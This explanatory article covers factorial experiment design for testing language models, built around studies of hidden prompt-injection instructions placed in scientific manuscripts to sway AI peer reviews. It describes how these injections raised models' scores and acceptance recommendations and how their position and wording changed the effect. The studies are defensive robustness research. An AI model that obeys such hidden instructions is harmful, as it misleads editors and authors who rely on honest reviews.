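# Factorial experiments on language-model robustness: conditions, repeated runs, run order and statistical tests

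## What a factorial experiment on a language model is

A factorial experiment varies two or more things, called factors, at once and tests every combination of their values. Statisticians developed the method in the 1920s and 1930s for field trials of fertilisers and crop varieties, and most applied sciences now use it. In experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the factors are typically the provider (the company whose model answers), the prompt (the wording of the request) and some change to the material the model works on.

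Suppose somebody wants to know whether a sentence hidden in a scientific manuscript makes a model review it more favorably. Comparing one review of the manuscript without the sentence to one review with it shows very little, because models usually generate text partly at random. The same manuscript under the same prompt can be rejected on one call and accepted on the next. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), a guide for testers at the US Department of Defense, therefore lists consistency under repeated identical input as something to measure separately.

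Repeating the quick comparison on many manuscripts helps only partly. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had each of four models judge 180 medical manuscripts twice, first unaltered and then with a hidden sentence intended to change its first verdict. DeepSeek-V3 changed its verdict on all 180, which chance can't plausibly explain. Claude Opus 4 changed its verdict on 57.2%, which is harder to interpret because the team never submitted the unaltered manuscripts a second time, so some of those verdicts might have changed without the hidden sentence.

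The gap between 57.2% and 100% also shows how much depends on the model. The prompt matters too, and its effect differs between models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that the performance of prompt formats correlates only weakly from one model to another. Comparing two models under a single fixed prompt therefore partly measures which model happens to suit that prompt. *TCARD* (2026), a paper on designing prompt experiments, similarly notes that asking a model to reason in steps before answering, a standard way to raise accuracy, lowers it on a range of tasks.

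### The vocabulary, on four invented numbers

A factor is something the experimenter varies, and its levels are the values it takes. O'Brien tabulates dozens of possible factors, from typing errors in the prompt to the file type of a document. A simple experiment might have two. The first is the prompt, with the levels "neutral" and "strict", and the second is the input, with the levels "control version" and "manipulated version". The experimenter makes both versions from the same manuscript, called the base input, and they differ only in the manipulation being tested.

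Crossing the two factors gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, called cells. Many papers call a cell a condition, though O'Brien notes that defence testers also use that word for a level. A run is one call to the model in one cell, on one base input, with no memory of earlier calls. Further runs in the same cell on the same base input are replicates. For instance, *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) varied several features of a prompt together, including its length, and sent every resulting prompt to a DeepSeek model eight times, so each cell has eight runs.

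Now suppose that an experimenter makes 30 runs in each of the four cells and counts how often the model recommends acceptance. The share of runs with that favourable verdict is the acceptance rate. These numbers are invented:

| | Control version | Manipulated version | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 6 of 30 = 20% | 24 of 30 = 80% | +60 points |
| Strict prompt | 3 of 30 = 10% | 9 of 30 = 30% | +20 points |
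| Effect of the strict prompt | −10 points | −50 points | |

The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factor. The manipulation's main effect is (60 + 20) / 2 = 40 percentage points. Pooling the runs gives the same 40-point difference, since the model accepted 33 of the 60 manipulated inputs (55%) and 9 of the 60 control inputs (15%). The main effect of the strict prompt is (−10 − 50) / 2 = −30 points.

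The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of the other. The manipulation adds 60 points under the neutral prompt and 20 under the strict one, so the interaction is 20 − 60 = −40 points. Starting from the prompt gives the same figure, since −50 − (−10) is also −40. Both routes are rearrangements of one sum over the four cells:

(strict, manipulated) − (strict, control) − (neutral, manipulated) + (neutral, control) = 30 − 10 − 80 + 20 = −40.

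Some statisticians halve this number, which would make it −20, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which convention each one uses.

If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of changes to the design and training of small language models, describes the alternative, in which one change alters how well another works. In the invented table the interaction is large, so the main effect of 40 points does not describe either prompt. Somebody deciding whether to adopt the strict prompt needs to know the separate effects of 60 and 20 points.

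Whether effects add up depends on the scale used to measure them. If a manipulation raises one model's rate from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 80%, it doubles both rates, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale, but there is an interaction of 30 percentage points on an additive scale. Yates (1935) made the same point about crops in *Complex Experiments*, saying that the statistician imposes the additive law provisionally and does not find it in the data.

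### Why cross the factors

The intuitive alternative to a factorial experiment is to change one thing at a time and hold everything else fixed. John Russell, director of the Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, recommended this in 1926, writing that "only one question should be asked at a time" (quoted in Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*). Fisher, who was Russell's statistician, replied in the same journal with *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). He called the maxim wholly mistaken and argued that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", and that if asked a single question, she will often refuse to answer until the experimenter has raised some other topic. Speed notes that Fisher could not yet point to one experiment successfully designed on these principles, so his case rested on argument.

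One argument for a factorial experiment is that it needs fewer runs than testing each factor separately. In the invented experiment of 120 runs, the experimenter estimates the effect of the manipulation by comparing 60 runs with the other 60, then regroups the same 120 runs and again compares 60 with 60 to estimate the effect of the prompt. Yates made the same point about field plots, writing that each one is "used twice over".

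Changing one thing at a time takes three cells: a baseline (neutral prompt, control version), the baseline with only the input changed, and the baseline with only the prompt changed. Comparing 60 runs with 60 for each change then takes 3 × 60 = 180 runs. With a third two-level factor, the crossed design has eight cells. At 15 runs per cell, the total is still 120 and each main effect still compares 60 runs with 60, but the one-at-a-time plan grows to 4 × 60 = 240 runs. In general, for *k* two-level factors, the one-at-a-time plan needs (*k* + 1)/2 times as many runs as the crossed design to estimate main effects with the same precision, provided that the results vary about equally in all cells.

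The saving applies to average effects. To estimate the manipulation's effect under the strict prompt alone, the experimenter can compare only 30 runs with 30 others, so the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) is √2, or about 1.4, times that of the main effect. Yates acknowledged this but thought the loss of precision was worth accepting, because a factorial experiment at least shows whether one factor's effect depends on the other.

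An experimenter who varies one factor at a time sees only three of the four cells: 20% at baseline, 80% with the manipulation alone and 10% with the strict prompt alone. Adding the two separate effects to the baseline predicts 20 + 60 − 10 = 70% for the fourth cell, which combines them. The table shows 30%, and the 40-point difference is the interaction. Without the fourth cell, the experimenter would probably dismiss the strict prompt as useless because it lowered the baseline by only 10 points, when in fact it cuts the manipulation's effect by two thirds, from 60 points to 20.

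Yates gave a real example of this from a trial on peas. Each combination of two fertilisers, nitrogen and potash, went onto six plots, and the total yields were 317.3 pounds with neither, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds on ground without potash and 19.6 on ground with it. Someone who tested nitrogen only on ground with potash would have dismissed its effect as trivial, which Yates called "a seriously erroneous judgment". Crossing the factors revealed this apparent interaction, but it was not statistically significant, so Yates recommended acting on the average effects until further trials showed the same pattern.

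Another argument for factorial experiments is that their results apply more widely. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, held that a conclusion has a "wider inductive basis" if the experimenter varies the other factors than if they keep them strictly constant, however many times they repeat the experiment. Yates illustrated this with a quarrel between two imaginary colleagues. One spends three years testing fertilisers on what seems the best variety of a crop. The other then announces a better variety, and neither can show that the fertiliser results still hold for it. Yates's remedy was to include a representative selection of varieties from the start. Anyone who tests language models faces the same problem, because companies replace the models every few months.

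The number of cells multiplies with every factor added, so five on-off switches already make 2⁵ = 32 cells. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* had 32 possible cells and ran a balanced selection of 16, each twice with different random seeds. This is called a fractional factorial design. It keeps much of the efficiency of a full factorial, but certain effects can't be distinguished from one another in the chosen cells, a problem called aliasing. Experiments on prompts and providers usually have few enough factors to run every cell.

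### A published example: hidden instructions in a medical manuscript

In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, a research letter in *JAMA Network Open*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden instruction can sway a model's review of a medical paper. The instruction was a short text that praised the article and recommended acceptance. It was invisible to human readers but included in the model's input. The experiment is small enough to understand easily and has most of the features, good and bad, that matter in planning such a study.

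Choi and colleagues used three models: Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI. They made four versions of one urology paper. One had no flaws, and the other three each had a flaw planted in a different section (methods, results or discussion). They call the unflawed version the "control", but in the vocabulary above, all four have a control version, without the hidden instruction, and a manipulated version, with it. They used a neutral prompt and a strict one meant to encourage criticism, and repeated every condition 30 times.

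The main outcomes were a review score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) and the rate of acceptance recommendations, both under the neutral prompt. For the scores the team used Welch's *t*-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, and for the rates Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions directly from the counts. These are the mean scores under the neutral prompt, with standard deviations in brackets:

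| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 (0.00) | 4.99 (0.09) | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 (0.50) | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 (0.24) | 4.85 (0.36) | 1.71 |

All three differences had *P* values below .001. Acceptance recommendations rose from 0% to nearly 100% for every model. *Invisible Text Injection*, the July 2025 preprint of the same study, gives the range as 99.2% to 100% in its abstract.

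The means and standard deviations here are more informative than the *P* values. Each mean covers 120 runs, 30 for each of the four versions. Claude 3 Haiku's mean of 4.99 and standard deviation of 0.09 are exactly what 119 fives and one four would give. The other standard deviation in its row is 0.00, so in that condition the model gave a 4 every time, to the sound paper and to all three flawed ones. Its smaller rise is therefore no sign of resistance, because the scale ends at 5 and its score rose by almost the full point available. GPT-4o mini's first standard deviation is too small for whole-number scores, which would need one of at least about 0.35 to go with a mean of 3.14. Some of the recorded scores must therefore have been fractions, perhaps half points or averages of several ratings.

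The results under the strict prompt show why crossing the factors is useful. With the hidden instruction, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still recommended acceptance in 100% of runs. Gemini's score rose by 2.98 points (95% confidence interval 2.95 to 3.00), compared with 2.50 under the neutral prompt. This is an interaction of about half a point in the wrong direction, because the strict prompt increased the instruction's effect. GPT-4o mini's acceptance rate stayed near 0%, an interaction of nearly −100 percentage points. Choi and colleagues do not consider this a successful defence, because GPT-4o mini recommended minor revision for every manuscript and its scores still rose significantly. If they had tested only one model or recorded only the acceptance rate, they would have reported something quite different about strict prompts.

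They also checked whether the models noticed the planted flaws. Under the stringent criterion, which required a model to find all the flaws, detection fell from 18.9% of reviews to 8.5% with the hidden instruction. Nearly all of that drop came from the methods flaw, where the rate fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. The rate for the other two was below 0.5% even without the instruction. Under the liberal criterion, which required a model to find at least one flaw, detection fell significantly only for the results section, from 74.4% to 62.2% (*P* = .003).

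The preprint and the letter disagree on how many calls the experiment involved. The preprint describes a 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 design with three models, three prompts (the third was one of "explicit rejection"), four versions, and the instruction present or absent. That makes 72 cells and, at 30 runs each, 2,160 calls. The letter lists three models, two prompts, four versions and "a 2 × 2 ITI factorial design", where ITI stands for invisible text injection. If the 2 × 2 means the two prompts crossed with the presence or absence of the instruction, there were 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 cells and 1,440 calls. Read literally, as a 2 × 2 on top of the two prompts, it would give 96 cells and 2,880 calls, but the letter names no further factor that would account for the extra cells.

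The detection rates help show which reading is right. Under the two-prompt reading, the 56.3% for the methods flaw would come from 3 × 2 × 30 = 180 reviews, but no whole number out of 180 gives that percentage (101 gives 56.1% and 102 gives 56.7%). Under the three-prompt reading, there are 270 reviews, and 152 of 270 is 56.3%. The *P* value of .003 for the results section also fits groups of 270 and is too small for groups of 180. So the team most likely made 2,160 calls, and the letter's detection rates most likely still include the runs under the third prompt, which does not appear in the letter.

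The omission also affects the letter's conclusion. The letter states that stricter prompts failed to mitigate the vulnerability, but it bases this on two levels of a factor that apparently had three. According to the preprint, the hidden instruction made no significant difference to scores at the missing level, the explicit-rejection prompt, unlike at the other two. It still impaired the detection of flaws, and an honest reviewer could hardly use such a prompt as a defence.

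The scores and rates above are evidence about three models as they were in May 2025, when the team ran the experiment. The models were small even then, and all three have since been superseded. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* describes Claude 3 Haiku as a model for near-instant answers to basic queries, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as retired on 20 April 2026. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, says Google's documentation gives 1 June 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 models. By September 2026 Google was releasing speech models numbered 3.8 in the Flash line.

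A later and much larger crossed experiment also tested GPT-4o mini, which gives some idea of how far the results generalize. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 144 papers with and without hidden instructions, running each combination of model, condition and paper ten times. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The average rise for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 together was about 2.6 points, but there was an interaction here too, because the effect on Gemini 3 Pro depended on the instructions' position. Long instructions at the beginning or middle of the longer papers raised its scores by more than 10 points, while instructions at the end, where GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable, had hardly any effect. Anthropic gave notice of Claude Opus 4.5's retirement on 23 November 2026, less than eight months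 after the report came out.

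## Choosing factors, control versions and outcomes

Before choosing any factors, it helps to write the planned comparison in one sentence. For an experiment on a hidden instruction, it might be: "How much more often does this model, called through its API under the neutral prompt, recommend acceptance when the manuscript contains the instruction than when it contains a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place?" (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which software calls a model.) This sentence includes the five things an experimenter needs to settle before running anything: a model, a route to it, a prompt, a control version and an outcome.

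The factors are the conditions the experimenter decides to vary. If the prompt is a factor, each of its levels is a single wording. Comparing one neutral prompt with one strict prompt therefore tells the experimenter about those two texts, and it takes several more strict wordings to say much about strict prompts in general. All the prompts should also request the answer in the same format, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the format.

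*Responsible AI in Construction Safety* (Sammour, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on 385 questions from safety certification exams. It crossed the model with three prompting techniques and three two-way choices about the form of the answer, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 cells. The prompt combination that was second best for GPT-4o, with 88.3% correct, was the worst for GPT-3.5, with 64.2%. An analysis of main effects alone would have missed this difference between the models, because none of the four prompt factors had a significant effect when averaged over all the cells.

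Crossing two factors makes sense only if every combination of levels is a different condition. In their design, one factor was whether the output included the model's reasoning, and another was whether the reasoning came before the answer. If the output has no reasoning, the second factor should make no difference, so 24 of the 48 cells were probably 12 pairs of near-duplicates. The published list of best and worst combinations includes three such pairs, and the accuracies within each pair differ by less than 0.3 percentage points.

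### What "provider" includes

When provider is a factor, each level includes a particular version of the model (a snapshot), default settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the output is), and the software that turns an uploaded file into text. On a chat website, it also includes a hidden system prompt, which the company places before the user's message, and perhaps web search and a memory of earlier conversations. If two providers give different results, any of these may be the reason.

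In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared models' benchmark results through chat websites and through the closest matching APIs. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways, covering seven systems and nine benchmarks. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs, and agreement between repeated runs was 2.1 points higher. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. They then added publicly circulating copies of the system prompts to the API requests and varied the sampling and reasoning settings, which shifted some results but did not reliably close the gap.

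Whether to test through the API or the chat website depends on what the experiment is meant to study. To study a model, the experimenter should call a dated snapshot through the API, extract the text from the manuscript themselves and record every setting. To study what happens when a busy reviewer uploads a manuscript to a chatbot, the experimenter should use the chat website, and the results then apply to the product as it was during the weeks of testing. Tomazini and colleagues chose the chat websites for roughly this reason. On a chat website, a label such as "GPT-4" is less specific than it seems, because companies generally don't disclose which snapshot their websites use.

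### Control versions and harmless insertions

A manipulated manuscript contains a particular message, but it has also been altered, and even a harmless alteration can change a model's answers. Comparing the manuscript with an unaltered control version therefore can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of alteration itself.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the first result alone is not evidence of gender bias. They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, comparing each effect with that of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests remained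 significant. With this stricter comparison, they still found a small gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

Rerunning the unaltered input is a weaker check than making harmless changes to it, because a model can look extremely stable across reruns and still be sensitive to such changes. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measured both kinds of variation on three model services. Between two runs of the same prompt, the difference in score had a standard deviation of 0.28 to 1.1 percentage points. For the model that varied least across reruns, a small Llama model, the typical figure after harmless changes to the prompt was about 58 times as large, or roughly 16 points.

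For hidden instructions, the natural extra control is a neutral sentence of about the same length, in the same position and hidden by the same method. Yang and colleagues used a similar control as their simpler baseline, a fixed irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt. The manipulation then has three levels: unaltered, neutral sentence and instruction. Replicates of the unaltered version show how much the answers vary by themselves. Comparing the unaltered and neutral versions shows the effect of inserting a hidden sentence, and comparing the neutral and instruction versions shows the effect of the instruction's content.

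A missing control matters more when the effect is small. Choi and colleagues did not include a control with an irrelevant sentence inserted, but such a sentence is very unlikely to have raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 2.5 to a perfect 5. With newer models, the average effect is sometimes only two or three percentage points, and inserting any sentence could account for all of it.

The experimenter also has to check that the manipulated text reached the model, because review software often shortens or cleans a paper first. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compares several automated review systems, one of which cuts off long papers to fit a smaller input limit. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a pipeline that removes captions, references and appendices and cuts the rest at 30,000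 characters. PDF conversion failed for 13 of its 232 papers, and the pipeline used only their abstracts. If an instruction had been in any of the lost parts, the model would have looked resistant only because it never received the instruction.

With an API, the experimenter can easily check that the inserted sentence reached the model by saving the exact text of each request and searching for it. A chat website doesn't show what its file reader extracted, so the experimenter has to ask the model to quote the passage, using a separate conversation so that the question doesn't influence a scored run. If the model doesn't mention the hidden text, that is only weak evidence that it didn't receive it. When Tomazini and colleagues warned the models about possible hidden recommendations, GPT-4 never reported finding one but changed its verdict on 83.3% of the manuscripts.

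### Verdicts that might have changed anyway

The study by Tomazini and colleagues shows how an awkward comparison can cause problems. In the second round, the hidden sentence always asked for the opposite of the model's verdict on the unaltered manuscript. A third round kept the hidden sentence and added a warning to the prompt. Across the four models, 608 of 720 verdicts (84.4%) changed between the first and second rounds.

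Without a rerun of the unaltered manuscripts, nobody knows how many of these verdicts would have changed anyway, but it is possible to calculate an upper limit. Suppose that a model ignores the manuscript and accepts at random with probability *p*. Its verdict changes if it accepts and then rejects, or rejects and then accepts, so the probability of a change is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

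GPT-4 accepted 85% of the manuscripts in the first round, which gives 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%. This is the worst case for that acceptance rate. If the model accepts some manuscripts almost always and others almost never, it changes its mind less often, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is small when *p* is near 0 or 1. The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Accepted in round one | Most changes expected by chance | Observed changes | Accept to reject | Reject to accept |
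|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.3% | 3.3% | 100% | 177 of 177 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7% | 15.3% | 97.8% | 161 of 165 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 25.5% | 82.8% | 124 of 153 | 25 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.2% | 29.2% | 57.2% | 88 of 148 | 15 of 32 |

With 180 manuscripts, the standard error of these chance rates is at most about 3.5 points, so all four models changed their verdicts far more often than they would have by answering at random. The chance rate can't exceed 50%, since 2*p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5.

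The calculation assumes, however, that nothing else changed between the rounds, and here the design is weak. The three conditions ran in a fixed sequence, and a different operator with a different account handled each one. If the second account had happened to get a stricter version of the model, many acceptances would have turned into rejections with no help from the hidden sentence. (Mixing the order of the conditions is the usual protection against such changes over time.)

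Judging by the last two columns, the hidden sentences clearly steered Gemini and GPT-4, and almost certainly DeepSeek. In round two, Gemini rejected 161 of the 165 manuscripts that asked for rejection and accepted all 15 that asked for acceptance. A model that had merely become stricter would have rejected nearly everything, including the manuscripts it had rejected before. GPT-4 and DeepSeek show nearly the same pattern as Gemini, although only three of DeepSeek's manuscripts asked for acceptance.

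Claude's results are less clear. In round two it accepted 60 of the 148 manuscripts with a hidden request for rejection (40.5%) and 15 of the 32 with a hidden request for acceptance (46.9%). A model that had become stricter for some unrelated reason and accepted about 42% of all manuscripts would produce almost the same figures. Claude had rejected the 32 manuscripts in the first round, so they were probably weaker, and their slightly higher acceptance rate suggests that the hidden sentence had some effect. But the table doesn't show how much of the 57.2% reversal rate this effect explains. Having the second operator rerun the unaltered manuscripts would have largely settled this.

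The warning prompt has a related problem. The team used it only on manipulated manuscripts, so one of the four combinations of prompt and manuscript version went untested. Claude's change rate fell from 57.2% to 38.9% with the warning, but the warning's effect on Claude's verdicts on clean manuscripts is unknown.

In a crossed version of the study, the team would have submitted each manuscript unaltered, with a harmless sentence, with a request for acceptance and with a request for rejection, each time under both prompts and regardless of the first verdict. That makes eight cells, or 180 × 4 × 8 = 5,760 calls instead of the 2,160 the team made by hand. The team would then have compared acceptance rates between cells, and random changes in verdict would largely have cancelled out because they occur in both directions in every cell.

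### Matched reviews from twelve models

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) came closer to this. They had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once clean and once with a hidden request for a positive review. Every paper got the same request, regardless of its first score. They listed a dated snapshot for each model, used the same review prompt for both versions and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness. Their design therefore avoids the main weakness of the medical study.

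The choice of outcome brings back part of the weakness. The team reports the effect of the request only for papers that the model had scored below 8 out of 10 when clean, and these papers had no second clean review. A paper that scores low partly by bad luck tends to score higher the next time, with or without a hidden request. Temperature 0 limits this effect but does not eliminate it, and the team warns of small variations between runs. GPT-5.4-mini raised the scores of 22.1% of its low-scoring NeurIPS papers but brought none of them up to 8, so the cause could be the request or ordinary variation. The share of papers whose scores fell would help to distinguish the two, but the published measures count only increases. Ordinary variation is a much less plausible explanation for the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised 68.6% of its low-scoring NeurIPS papers to 8 or above.

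Selecting papers by each model's own clean score also means that the models are tested on different sets of papers. GPT-5.4-mini scored all the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, whereas Llama 3.3 70B scored only 2.7% of them (about eight papers) that low. Llama's reported rate of 37.5% for that conference is therefore three papers out of eight.

In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, the team varied the position of the request (four levels), the number of repetitions (five) and the wording (five). A fully crossed design would have 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 cells, but the results table has only 14 rows, so the team varied one factor at a time. Two pairs of rows are identical, which leaves 12 different cells. The row for a single repetition matches the row for the first-quarter position, and the row for one of the wordings matches the row for the top position. The team therefore apparently tested repetitions with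 the request a quarter of the way into the paper, and wordings with the request at the top.

They conclude that wording matters most, because the share of papers lifted to 8 or above ranged from 31.6% to 100% across wordings but only from 48.1% to 87.3% across positions. This holds for the wordings at the top of the paper. We can't tell from these 12 cells whether the weakest wording would also be weak at the bottom, where the standard request worked best, because that depends on the interaction between wording and position.

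### Full and fractional designs

If a hundred cells is too many, a fractional design can reduce the number. A full design with *k* two-level factors has 2ᵏ cells, and a half or quarter fraction runs only that share of them. Running fewer cells causes aliasing, which means that some effects cannot be separated from one another, so the results can be misleading.

Take three factors with two levels each: provider (A or B), prompt (neutral or strict) and input (control or manipulated). The full design has eight cells. The standard half fraction keeps four, chosen so that each level of each factor appears twice. Suppose that the manipulation does nothing at all, that provider A accepts 10% of manuscripts under either prompt, and that provider B accepts 50% under the neutral prompt and 10% under the strict one. With these invented rates, the four cells give:

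| Provider | Prompt | Input | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict | Manipulated | 10% |
| B | Neutral | Manipulated | 50% |
| A | Neutral | Control | 10% |
| B | Strict | Control | 10% |

The manipulated inputs average 30% and the control inputs 10%, so a manipulation that has no effect appears to add 20 points. The difference comes from the interaction between provider and prompt, which this fraction of the design can't separate from the main effect of the manipulation. More runs would make the 20-point estimate more precise but would not separate the two effects.

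Running only a fraction of the combinations is safer with more factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used the 16 of its 32 combinations that have an odd number of its five switches turned on. In this design, each main effect is mixed only with the interaction of the other four switches, and each two-way interaction only with the interaction of the other three. Experimenters usually assume that interactions of three or more switches are small. That is often reasonable, but running the same combinations again with a new random seed, as that study did, does not test it.

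For very large designs, a computer can choose the cells. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, had eight factors with 30,720 possible combinations. Its algorithm picked 242 of them to estimate 232 quantities as precisely as possible. Any effect left out of those 232 can distort the estimates. Sammour and colleagues instead drew 16 of their 48 combinations at random for a second experiment and called this a fractional factorial design. But a random draw doesn't guarantee balance, and the experimenter has to work out afterwards which effects are confounded.

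A fractional design also helps less than people tend to expect. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) compares full and fractional designs with the same total number of runs. In a half fraction, each cell gets twice as many runs, but each effect is estimated from half as many cells. These changes cancel out, so on average over the possible fractions, the usual standard errors are no smaller than in the full design. A fraction is therefore useful when each new cell takes a lot of work or compute, such as training another model. With an API, a new cell takes only a few lines of code, and an experimenter can spread 240 calls over eight cells as easily as over four. There is rarely a good reason to leave out any combination of provider, prompt and manipulation.

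### Defining the score and the acceptance rate

Outcomes need exact definitions before the first run, because reasonable definitions can give opposite answers. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the hidden instruction raised GPT-4o mini's scores under the strict prompt, but the acceptance rate stayed near 0% because the model always recommended minor revision. Many editors would regard minor revision as good news for the author. If the team had counted it as acceptance, the rate with the hidden instruction would have been about 100%. The size of the effect would then have depended on how often the model recommended minor revision without the instruction, which the letter does not report separately.

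Either definition can be used. The hidden instruction asked for acceptance without revision, so the narrow definition measures whether the model followed it exactly, and the broad one measures whether the author benefits. It is safest to have the model choose from a fixed list (reject, major revision, minor revision, accept), record its exact choice, and specify in advance which choices count as favourable in the main analysis. The other definition can be a secondary outcome.

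When experimenters derive acceptance from a score, the cut-off matters just as much. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o mini rate all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025 from 1 to 10 based on title and abstract, and counted 6 or more as acceptance. Human reviewers had scored 59.5% of the papers below 6, but the model rated only 0.5% of those papers below 6. Only 1.8% of all its ratings were below 7, so with a cut-off of 6 a hidden instruction could hardly have raised the acceptance rate, however strongly it affected the model. Matching the human reviewers' rejection rate would have required a cut-off of 7.67 on the average of three runs.

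An experimenter can detect such problems with a few dozen pilot runs. These should use only control versions, because someone who chooses the cut-off after seeing the manipulated results can choose the one that produces the largest effect. The cut-off should also match the wording of the prompt. Huang and Zhou's prompt defined 5 and 6 as "borderline" and 7 and 8 as "accept", so a model that gave a 6 had not recommended acceptance.

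The values a scale allows also matter. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, models could give any whole number to NeurIPS papers, but only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 to ICLR papers. An ICLR paper with a 6 can rise only to 8 or 10, and the team treats 8 as the level for acceptance, whereas a NeurIPS paper with a 6 can rise to 7. This may explain some of the differences between the conferences.

### Refusals, unreadable answers and retries

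Some calls produce no usable verdict. The model may refuse, give an answer the software can't read, or reach the length limit before its conclusion, or the connection may fail. These failures are rarely spread evenly across the cells, so the rule for counting them can change the result.

In the second round of the study by Tomazini and colleagues, Claude noticed the hidden sentence in 19 manuscripts and declined to review them on ethical grounds. The published rate of 103 changed verdicts out of 180 still has all the manuscripts in its denominator, so the team must have counted the refusals as either changed or unchanged. The article does not say which. The possibilities are:

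| If the published count has the 19 refusals among the | Leaving them out gives | Moving them to the other side gives |
|---|---|---|
| 103 changed verdicts | 84 of 161 = 52.2% | 84 of 180 = 46.7% |
| 77 unchanged verdicts | 103 of 161 = 64.0% | 122 of 180 = 67.8% |

Claude's rate could be anywhere from 46.7% to 67.8%, depending only on how refusals are classified. It is the lowest of the four models in every case, but the gap to GPT-4's 82.8% ranges from 15 to 36 points. A refusal that exposes the manipulation is arguably the best response a model can give here, and classifying it as "changed" or "unchanged" doesn't capture that.

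Refusals should be counted separately from malformed answers. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of models that grade other texts, reports 1,000 calls to a Claude Sonnet model on medical material, which produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers. Counting the refusals as malformed would give a format failure rate of 41.7%, compared with 22.4% among the 751 calls that the model attempted to answer.

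Researchers disagree about how to handle missing verdicts. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every non-answer as wrong, so that a model can't improve its score by skipping hard questions. That suits an exam, where a missing answer gets no marks. *GYROval* (2026) measures cultural values, so its questions have no right answers. It leaves refusals out, reports how many there were for each model and condition, and repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to the same item.

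If many verdicts are missing, it is more informative to calculate the result under the two most extreme assumptions about them. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, 5,965 of 84,088 answers (7.1%) could not be read as yes or no. Two models produced more than two thirds of these, while another produced only 4 in 8,190 answers. The author recalculated the effect twice, first assigning all the missing answers in the way that most favoured it and then in the way that most opposed it. The direction of the effect was the same both times, but its size changed. In an acceptance experiment, the equivalent is to count every missing verdict in the manipulated cell as a rejection and every one in the control cell as an acceptance, and then to do the reverse.

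Experiments also need a rule for retries, because retrying can hide refusals. If a model refuses half of the manipulated manuscripts and accepts the other half, software that repeats each call until it gets a verdict will record 100% acceptance and no refusals. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical safety refusals, therefore allowed retries only for technical failures defined in advance, with the same inputs and settings, and never because of an answer's content. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) similarly allows at most one retry after a network error and keeps refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers in the data with a flag.

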